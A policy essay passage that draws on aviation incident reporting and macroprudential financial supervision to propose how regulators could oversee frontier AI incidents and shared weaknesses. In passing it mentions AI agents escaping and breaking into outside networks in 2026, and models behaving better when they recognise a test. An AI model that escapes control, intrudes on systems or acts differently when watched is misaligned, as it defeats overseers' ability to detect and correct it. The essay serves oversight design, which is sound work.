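Aviation authorities have pooled incident reports from competing companies for fifty years, with far more data than the AI Office or Cal OES is likely to receive. The American system began after an accident that shared information might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

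### Europe's shared database

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires people who work in civil aviation to report "occurrences". These include events that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected, so the duty applies even when no harm occurs. The regulation lists broad categories, such as near collisions and system malfunctions. According to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a separate EU list classifies the individual events.

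Individual workers as well as companies must report occurrences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and the people who fuel and load aircraft have 72 hours after learning of an occurrence to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority, or EASA if EASA certified the company. Companies and authorities must also run voluntary reporting channels for people and hazards that the mandatory rules do not cover.

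Every stored report needs a date, a location, a narrative, an event type and a risk classification, plus details such as the aircraft's model, serial number and phase of flight. National databases must be compatible with ECCAIRS, the reporting software that EU countries share, and with a standard vocabulary from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Officials in Portugal and Finland should therefore give the same kind of engine failure the same code. Officials can enter "unknown" when a reporter leaves something out, although the regulation discourages this.

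Suppose that on 2 March an airliner descending towards Lyon comes close to a helicopter, and a cockpit alarm instructs the crew to climb. Nobody is hurt. If everyone takes as long as the rules allow, the report moves as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The captain reports the event to the airline |
| 8 March | The airline reports it to the French authority |
| 15 March | The authority enters it in the national database (an assumed date, since this step has no deadline) |
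| 4 April | The airline sends its preliminary analysis and planned action, if it has found a safety risk |
| 14 April | The authority copies the report to the European Central Repository |
| 5 June | The airline normally has to have sent its final analysis |
| The following year | France counts the event in its annual safety review |

The air traffic controller has to report the same event, and the helicopter pilot probably does too. All three reports contain the date, the place and the aircraft involved, so officials can match them easily. The authority also checks the risk classification against a common European scheme, which helps officials pick out individual events that need quick action and find the areas of greatest risk across many reports.

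Any aviation regulator or accident investigator in the EU can read the captain's report of the frightening descent into Lyon in the European Central Repository. A network of analysts from the Commission, EASA and national authorities studies the combined data. At least once a year, France must publish trends, the action it has taken, and anonymised totals that count the captain's report. EASA includes the results of the EU-wide analysis in its annual review.

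The regulation forbids authorities and companies from using reports to assign blame. National databases can't contain anyone's name. Subject to national criminal law, authorities can't start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, and employers can't punish people who make a report or are mentioned in one. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Employers must also tell staff what they did about reported problems, because people are more likely to report again if they can see a result.

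### A neutral recipient in the United States

American pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system and chose NASA to run it because NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules or investigate accidents.

The FAA offers limited immunity in return for a report, under conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA later establishes the violation from other evidence. The offer excludes crimes, accidents and anyone with an FAA violation in the previous five years.

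Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event into one record. When they analyse a report in full, they may phone the reporter to clear up details, and they code the event in standard terms. A colleague then checks the coding. NASA then removes the identifying details and destroys the original. This protects the reporter very well, but if analysts suspect a common cause two years later, they can't phone the reporters to ask about it.

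The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can act on it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. The reports have also influenced national rules, contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

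### Pooled airline data and the Denver approach

Written reports miss events that nobody notices or bothers to write down. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which combines reports with flight recordings, radar tracks and weather data. It began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. They take part on the understanding that others will use their sensitive data only to improve safety. Since 2010 airlines have been able to compare their results with an anonymised industry norm.

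The best-documented result comes from two parallel runways at Denver, where aircraft approaching side by side kept setting off the collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend. In June 2019, controllers began keeping the two streams 1,000 feet apart in height until they lined up with the runways. The FAA (2022) found fewer alarms before the aircraft lined up and more afterward, so the overall rate had hardly changed. An FAA and industry team, with analysis from ASIAS, then adopted an approach to one runway at a three-degree angle. NBAA (2023), a business aviation association, told its members in November 2023 that the FAA would introduce it.

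The data showed that the first repair mostly moved the problem elsewhere, so a regulator that counted only the early alarms would have concluded that it had worked. ASIAS describes the work as a decade-long effort, but its history includes no figure for alarms since the new approach began.

It is also hard to prove how many accidents these systems have prevented. The fatal accident rate in American commercial aviation fell by 83% in the decade to 2007, but ASIAS only started that year, so it can't explain the decline. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its own system has prevented.

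### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the danger had been visible in several databases for years. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the figures:

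| What the data recorded near the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance instructions to pilots, for any kind of traffic | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

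The last row corresponds to the total that the NTSB announced in March 2025. KBIA (2025), a public radio station in Missouri, reported that total as 15,214 encounters during 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Helicopter pilots near the airport often flew close to airliners they could see, with a controller's permission, and had no particular reason to report it, so dividing the first row by the last wouldn't give a reporting rate. But a regulator who relied on pilots' reports would have thought close calls happened about once a month, when radar showed about a dozen encounters a day.

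Underreporting was worse in the Army. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Investigators don't know why, but Homendy cites research in which pilots said they didn't report hazards because of the effort involved, fear of the consequences and doubt that reporting would change anything. The Army also didn't participate in ASIAS. At the FAA, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist, who would speak only after she retired, described events that colleagues were required to report but didn't.

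The FAA already had enough data to see the risk, though, so missing reports don't explain the accident. An automated FAA system for finding dangerous encounters flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally look for pilots' reports about the same event. An FAA manager acknowledged that two reviewers might judge collision risk differently. ASIAS could have used the encounter data behind the figure of 390 a month but didn't actively monitor it.

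Some controllers had recognized the danger on their own. After a near miss in 2013, a group at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route on which the 2025 collision happened. The route stayed where it was, and members recalled that senior managers didn't explain why. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

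The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause of the accident. Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. Years earlier, Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) had already reported a government watchdog's conclusion that the FAA was collecting controllers' reports of their own mistakes without using them effectively.

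The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and to publish a database of these encounters. Without a standard measure, officials can't easily compare two airports or track one airport over time. In November 2026, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that even after a fatal accident, safety gaps remained around the airport, including an unresolved conflict over helicopter altitudes.

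The 874 flagged events are probably the most useful part of this history for the AI Office and Cal OES. The reviewers examined each event, but only to see whether it broke a rule. An AI Office official who checks each incident report only for compliance with Article 55 could make the same mistake, even if the files are all in order.

### What frontier AI could borrow

NASA lists railways, healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have adopted or imitated its reporting model. Bommasani and colleagues, who want adverse event reporting for AI, argue that the history of other industries can guide AI policy. The features of aviation reporting that would help AI most are the broad trigger for reports, the duty on individuals to report, the neutral recipient, the common codes and the feedback.

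A reporting trigger like aviation's would cover events that could endanger someone if nobody corrected the cause. The escapes of summer 2026 would then have been reportable under both AI reporting systems, regardless of how much damage they did. The EU's separate list of aviation events shows how to keep such a broad trigger workable. Officials can update the list without amending the law, and a shorter version applies to simpler aircraft. Smaller AI developers could similarly have a shorter list.

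Placing the reporting duty on individuals would cover people whom the AI laws do not, such as employees of the testing contractor Irregular. The aviation rules cover staff at maintenance and fuelling firms as well as at airlines. Under an equivalent rule, an engineer at Irregular who found the open internet connection would have had 72 hours to report it internally, and the company would then have had to tell the authority.

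Sending reports to a neutral body would be a bigger change. The AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, and Cal OES can pass their reports to other state agencies. A body like NASA could take confidential reports about AI models from employees and contractors, remove the names, and warn everyone affected. Even if readers could guess which company a report came from, an engineer at a company with thousands of staff would still have real protection.

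Immunity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. Pilots can die from their own honest mistakes, so the FAA can reasonably assume they don't want to repeat them. Regulators can't assume the same of an AI developer, which can profit from taking risks that fall mainly on other people. Immunity also wouldn't stop private lawsuits, which the EU's aviation regulation leaves to national law. Even in aviation, the argument over protection continues. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order shielding certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

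Common codes would address some of the gaps in AI report formats. Aviation databases record details as specific as an aircraft's serial number, but pilots still describe the event in their own words.

Feedback should go to everyone involved in an event as well as to the person who reported it. Before the Washington collision, helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify everyone involved while the relevant data still exists. An AI authority could also notify a company whose systems an agent has entered, or a developer whose model appears in someone else's report.

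### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation's methods depend on a large number of reports. At NASA's rate of one alert per 280 reports, an AI authority that received 60 reports a year would issue an alert about once every five years. AI incident reports should be more serious on average, so a larger share would probably lead to alerts, but officials still couldn't wait for a statistical trend. They would have to read each report closely and look for shared causes, which is closer to accident investigation than to running a large database.

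Aviation also has natural measures of exposure, such as flights and flying hours, while frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The 15,214 encounters near Washington amount to one for every 62 take-offs and landings, and an analyst could calculate a comparable rate for Chicago.

Without a measure of exposure, counts are easy to misread. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop in flying is an obvious explanation, so the fall isn't evidence that flying became safer. An AI authority couldn't explain a similar fall so easily. Even in aviation, the cause isn't always clear. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers a voluntary programme, records a fall from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June, and suggests that the season, better safety and lower participation may all have contributed.

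Frontier models also change much faster than aircraft or runways. Denver's parallel runways did not move during the ten years it took to change the approach. A model that caused an incident may be obsolete by the time officials have ten similar cases, and its successor may fail differently. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature, partly because there is no rigorous science of evaluating it. That makes it harder to decide which incidents are alike. Officials would probably learn more from an AI database about things that outlast a model, such as testing contractors, monitoring software and the way developers give agents access to the internet.

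Finally, aviation authorities can check reports against radar. Ground stations had recorded where the aircraft were, so the NTSB could count encounters that no pilot had mentioned. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a sample of developers' logs. If the AI Office requested such a sample, someone would need to search it for danger as well as violations, which nobody was doing properly for the airspace around Washington.

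## System-wide financial supervision as a model

Banking crises are too rare for financial supervisors to learn mainly by counting events, as aviation authorities do, so supervisors look for weaknesses that several firms share before any of those firms fails. This is macroprudential supervision, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable. In the older, microprudential approach, supervisors check whether each firm is sound. Most governments built institutions for macroprudential supervision only after the 2007–09 financial crisis.

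### Why checking each bank wasn't enough

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly judged banks one at a time, checking whether each had enough capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) for its risks. Banks, investment firms and insurers had all come to depend on American house prices, often through securities that rating agencies considered very safe. Each firm's holdings could look reasonable when examined alone. When house prices fell, the firms lost money at the same time, and those that sold assets to raise cash pushed down the value of what the others still held.

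Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had described this danger years earlier. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000), then its general manager, compared the financial system to a portfolio in which each bank is one security. A macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, while a microprudential supervisor gives every security equal and separate attention.

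Crockett thought the financial system could be stable without every bank being sound, because the occasional failure of one bank does little harm. He also thought that making each bank sound might not be enough, because banks can harm the system when they all protect themselves in the same way. A careful bank lends less in a recession, but if every bank does that, the recession gets worse and more borrowers default, including the careful bank's own.

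He also warned against relying on comparisons between a firm and its peers, because "deviations from average behaviour assume that the average is correct". An AI Office official who asks only whether a developer's monitoring is worse than its competitors' would miss a flaw that all the developers share.

His colleague Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, described two ways a crisis can start. In the first, one firm collapses and drags down its lenders and other firms tied to it. In the second, many firms are exposed to the same risk and get into trouble together. Borio argued that the second kind had caused most of the major crises, including those in East Asia, Japan and the Nordic countries, but that supervisors understood it less well. The shared tester behind four developers' break-ins in 2026 is a small example of the second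 kind in AI.

Borio added that measures of risk tend to look best near the top of a boom, when the danger is greatest, because high prices and easy credit hide growing weaknesses. Supervisors are better at judging which of two banks is riskier than at judging whether all banks are riskier than they were three years ago.

### Five developers and one shared cause

Suppose five AI developers each have a 2% chance per year of a particular serious failure, such as losing all records of what their agents are doing. In one scenario, each developer has its own monitoring program and the failures are independent. In the other, all five use the same program and either all fail or none does.

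If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly three of the five developers fail in the same year is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five. Adding the chances of four or five failures gives about a 0.008% chance that at least three fail.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's chance of failing in a year | 2% | 2% |
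| Average number of failures per year, all five together | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that three or more fail in the same year | about 0.008% | 2% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | 36% | 82% |

An official can learn only the first row from the five separate files, and that row is the same in both versions. Yet a year with at least three failures is about 250 times as likely when the developers share a cause. The last row is even more awkward for a regulator, because the industry with the shared weakness is much more likely to go ten years without an incident. A good record may therefore make officials relax when the developers do share a weakness.

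Even if the shared cause accounts for only about half of each developer's risk, the chance of three or more failures in a year is still about 1%.

A regulator can also create this problem by giving good advice. Suppose the five developers use five different monitoring programs, each with a 3% chance of failing in a given year, and an official persuades them all to switch to the same better program, which has a 2% chance. Each developer is now safer, but the chance that at least three of them lose their records in the same year has risen from about 0.03% to 2%. An article on the economics site VoxEU describes a similar problem in finance, arguing that when prices fall, prudent firms have to sell into the falling market, and that uniform rules for individual firms make the downward spiral worse.

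The official's advice could still be right if losing the records at one developer is nearly as bad as losing them at five. But someone has to compare the two risks, and a person who sees only one file wouldn't know to do so.

### Common forms and identifiers

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators and other firms struggled to work out who was exposed to it, partly because databases used different names for its many subsidiaries. Governments responded by supporting the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that uniquely identifies a legal entity worldwide. Analysts can use it to add up many firms' exposures to the same company without guessing whether similar names refer to the same business.

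Banks also file standard forms. Large US bank holding companies, for example, report their assets and liabilities to the Federal Reserve on the FR Y-9C. Banks still explain their strategies in their own words, but the forms let an analyst compare one bank's short-term debt with another's.

The EU has extended system-wide supervision to the technology suppliers of financial firms. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers in a common format. Supervisors combine the registers to see which suppliers the financial system depends on, name the critical ones, and oversee them directly. The first group, named in November 2025, includes the big American cloud companies. A supplier can come under supervision because so many financial firms rely on it, even if it isn't a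 financial firm itself. Neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor SB 53 extends supervision to testing contractors on this basis.

### Boards that watch the system

In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. The council reports to Congress every year on emerging threats and can recommend stricter rules to its member agencies. It can also place a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. An Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury supports the council with data and analysis, and can subpoena information from financial firms. Congress gave the office's analysts the specific job of looking across firms, so this work doesn't have to compete with investigations of individual banks.

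The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in the same year. It brings together central banks and financial supervisors but has no power over any bank. The Czech National Bank's *ESRB Warnings and Recommendations* explains that when the board sees a significant risk, it can issue a warning, monitor the risk, and follow up with a recommendation if necessary. Recommendations can go to the EU as a whole, national governments, the Commission, or European and national supervisors. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations*, the board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, bearing in mind that publicity can encourage compliance.

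The recommendations aren't binding, but recipients must "act or explain". They have to tell the board, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU what they have done about a recommendation, and justify themselves if they have done nothing.

### Stress tests for many firms at once

In a stress test, supervisors apply the same hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, to a group of banks and calculate whether each would survive. The first big American test, in 2009, covered 19 bank holding companies and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. The results helped restore confidence, partly because the authorities published them for each bank.

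Giving banks a common scenario makes their results comparable, but the test can still assess each bank in isolation. The Bank of England went further in an exercise that ended in 2024, which covered insurers, pension funds and hedge funds as well as banks. It asked the firms how they would respond to a market shock, worked out the combined effect of their answers, and then asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that banks said they wouldn't make. Each fund's plan looked sensible by itself, and seeing that it would fail required reading the banks' answers too.

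Stress tests can also give false comfort. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, but four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks.

### CoVaR

Economists have proposed many ways to measure how closely a firm's troubles go together with trouble in the whole system. One of the best known is CoVaR, from Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*. It builds on value at risk (VaR), which banks already use to describe their own possible losses. If Xᵢ is firm i's loss in a week, its 99% VaR is the number that satisfies

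Pr(Xᵢ ≤ VaRᵢ) = 99%

In words, the firm loses no more than this amount in 99 weeks out of 100. The "Co" stands for "conditional". CoVaR is the value at risk of the *whole system*, given that firm i is in a particular state:

Pr(X_system ≤ CoVaR, given the state of firm i) = 99%

The main measure is the difference between two such values, one for when firm i is in distress and one for when it is having an ordinary week:

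ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(when Xᵢ = VaRᵢ) − CoVaR(when Xᵢ = median loss)

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate it with a method called quantile regression, which finds how far the system's bad-week loss rises for each percentage point that firm i loses. If that slope is βᵢ, then

ΔCoVaRᵢ = βᵢ × (VaRᵢ − median loss)

Suppose two hypothetical banks each have a VaR of 12% and a median loss of zero. The first has a slope of 0.1, which gives a ΔCoVaR of 1.2 percentage points, and the second has a slope of 0.5, which gives 6 percentage points. A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own VaR would treat them as equally risky.

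ΔCoVaR is also high for each firm in a group of small firms that hold the same positions, because when one is in distress the others usually are too. None of them could bring down the system alone, but Adrian and Brunnermeier call such firms "systemic as a herd".

"CoVaR" used weekly share prices of 1,823 American financial companies between 1971 and 2013. Large firms, firms with a lot of debt, and firms that funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later. A forward-looking version, using only data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared in the financial crisis that followed, which is useful but leaves most of it unpredicted.

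A high ΔCoVaR doesn't show that a firm causes trouble for others, since the same recession may be hurting all of them. Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves advise regulators not to make the measure an explicit target.

### How well the warnings have worked

The evidence on whether the boards' warnings work is mixed. Most of it concerns whether officials did what a board asked, which is easier to measure than whether the financial system became safer.

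The ESRB has had clear success in getting authorities to follow its recommendation on the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Crockett had argued for this kind of defence in 2000. According to JD Supra, the board's second assessment found every national authority and the European Central Bank fully or largely compliant.

The board had less success with housing. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because the weaknesses were still there. The warnings had identified the right countries, but three years later most of them had not done enough, since politicians are reluctant to make mortgages harder to get.

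The process is also slow. In 2019 the board recommended that national authorities share more data about banks' foreign branches. Authorities had until the end of 2023 to report what they had done, but the deadline was extended to June 2025, and the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) came out in January 2026. In December 2021 the board recommended a European framework to coordinate authorities during a major cyber incident. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) on one part of that recommendation came out in June 2026, four and a half years later, a period in which developers released several generations of AI models.

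Even the board's access to data has remained an issue. The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a high-level group, devotes a chapter to it.

The American council's record has similar problems. In 2012 it proposed reforms to money market funds. Investors treat these funds almost like bank accounts and had rushed to withdraw their money in 2008. The securities regulator adopted more limited reforms in 2014. In March 2020 investors rushed to withdraw from some of the funds again, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. The council also placed four large companies under Federal Reserve supervision in 2013 and 2014. One of them, MetLife, successfully challenged the decision in court, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

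These cases suggest that a board can be good at identifying shared weaknesses and still fail to get them fixed. Neither the AI Office nor Cal OES even has a duty to look for them.

### What the tools would look like for AI

The register of suppliers is the easiest tool to copy. Once a year and after any major change, each developer would list the outside firms and software it depends on for testing, monitoring, computing, security and training data. It would use standard identifiers and say how long it would take to replace each supplier or product. Legal Entity Identifiers already exist for companies, but officials would need to create similar codes for model versions and use existing software names consistently.

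With such a register, an official who learned of a fault in a monitoring program could find within minutes every registered developer that used it. The official could also act before any fault appeared. If four of five developers relied on one testing contractor, that contractor would deserve close attention even if it had 50 employees and never trained a model. Borio would set controls according to how much each institution adds to the risk of the whole system. The compute thresholds in the two AI laws aren't designed to measure that contribution.

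Common scenario tests would show how developers react to an incident. The AI Office could ask every provider of a model with systemic risk to respond to the same scenario, in which an outside firm reports on a Friday evening that an unknown agent is inside its network, and the supplier of the provider's monitoring software is offline until Monday. Each provider would explain how it would find out whether the agent was its own, how quickly it could stop all its agents, and whom it would call. A second round could reveal problems that the individual answers don't show. For example, four developers might all plan to hire the same incident-response company, which has enough staff to help only two of them.

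Officials could also use the idea behind CoVaR, though not its data. Suppose an evaluator tries the same 1,000 attacks on the safeguards of models A and B, and 50 attacks (5%) succeed against each model. If the failures were unrelated, two or three attacks would work on both. If 30 do, an attack that works on A has a 60% chance of working on B, while one that fails on A has only about a 2% chance (20 out of 950). The gap of 58 percentage points measures how strongly the two models' weaknesses overlap. Officials could not calculate it from two model reports that each stated "95% of attacks blocked". Someone would have to run the same attacks on both models and keep the individual results.

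Someone would have to do this work regularly. A small unit with access to every developer's files could write a yearly assessment of shared weaknesses and send recommendations to the AI Office, which would have to act on them or explain why it hasn't. At present the Office can close a qualified alert without telling the scientific panel why. The unit could also send some recommendations to developers, such as asking every developer that relies on one testing contractor to arrange an alternative within six months or explain why it hasn't.

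### Canada's Technology Stability Board

The best-known proposal for a new institution, from Canada, is an international body for technology stability modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Board from 2011 to 2018, supported the idea in September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies to look for risks to the world's financial system and agree on standards.

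Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G20 countries and then, on 22 September, with his G7 counterparts. On 3 December he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

Others have supported the proposal or made similar arguments. November's open letter asked EU leaders to back Canada's board, Uuk reports. Commissioner Virkkunen has been pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion are often international and likely to recur. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald 2026, *New AI models pose risk to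 global financial system*).

The Canadian proposal is less macroprudential than its name suggests. Solomon says the board would evaluate AI models before their release. That could be very valuable, but it checks one product at a time, and the Financial Stability Board does nothing like it for banks. Five models could each pass the board's tests and still share a weakness that the tests didn't cover. To do what its name suggests, the board would also need to compare results across models, ask what the developers had in common, and receive incident reports from the AI Office and its counterparts. Canada could easily add these tasks while the board is still an idea.

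### Objections and replies

A supervisor can add up loans and debts across banks because they are all in euros. AI risks have no common unit, so nobody can add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of losing control of a model, or calculate a single figure for the industry's total risk. A supplier register is still possible, because it can list the contractors each developer uses without a common unit. Banks' technology registers work the same way and record much that never appears in their accounts.

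The measures are also weak. The CoVaR forecast drew on 36 years of share prices and still missed most of what happened in the crisis, and AI officials would have only a few dozen incidents to work from. *Macroprudential frameworks* (Borio, 2014) described macroprudential measures as "still very much work in progress" six years after Lehman failed. An AI authority should therefore distrust any index that looks precise. But the difference between 0.008% and 2% is so large that even a very rough estimate of how much developers share would improve on treating their failures as independent.

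The 2% in the example applies to accidents. Deliberate attacks are a harder problem, because a criminal or hostile government that found a flaw in a shared program could choose when to use it and attack every developer on the same day. A map of shared components would show such an attacker where to look, so officials would have to protect it at least as well as the incident reports. AI models may also behave better when they recognise a scenario as a test, a problem that does not arise when regulators stress-test banks' loan books.

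Traders also hunt for weaknesses and profit from them, so this contrast is somewhat overstated. Borio's macroprudential researcher already studies games between people who react to one another, rather than games against nature. Attackers gain more from a flaw that works on five companies than from one that works on a single company, so it is more important for officials to find shared flaws before attackers do. Officials could limit the danger by splitting the map between a few secure teams, changing the scenarios every year, and publishing general advice without naming components.

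A single firm's failure can matter more in AI than in finance, which counts against copying financial supervision too closely. Crockett could accept the occasional failure of a single bank because depositors can be insured and other banks can take over its customers. If one developer's model helped someone make a biological weapon, good safeguards at the other four would not undo the harm. System-level supervision therefore has to supplement the checks on each developer, and a regulator with 40 people shouldn't take half of them off those checks to staff it.

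Finally, a new board might have a broad mandate but no power to enforce its advice. The ESRB's experience with housing shows that this can happen even with "act or explain", and an international board would depend on national governments, some of which oppose international regulation of AI. In the EU, at least, the Commission already has the powers it would need. If a system-level unit found that five providers relied on the same faulty program, the AI Office could promptly send each of them a request. This would be harder in California, where Cal OES could pass on the warning but couldn't make the developers answer.
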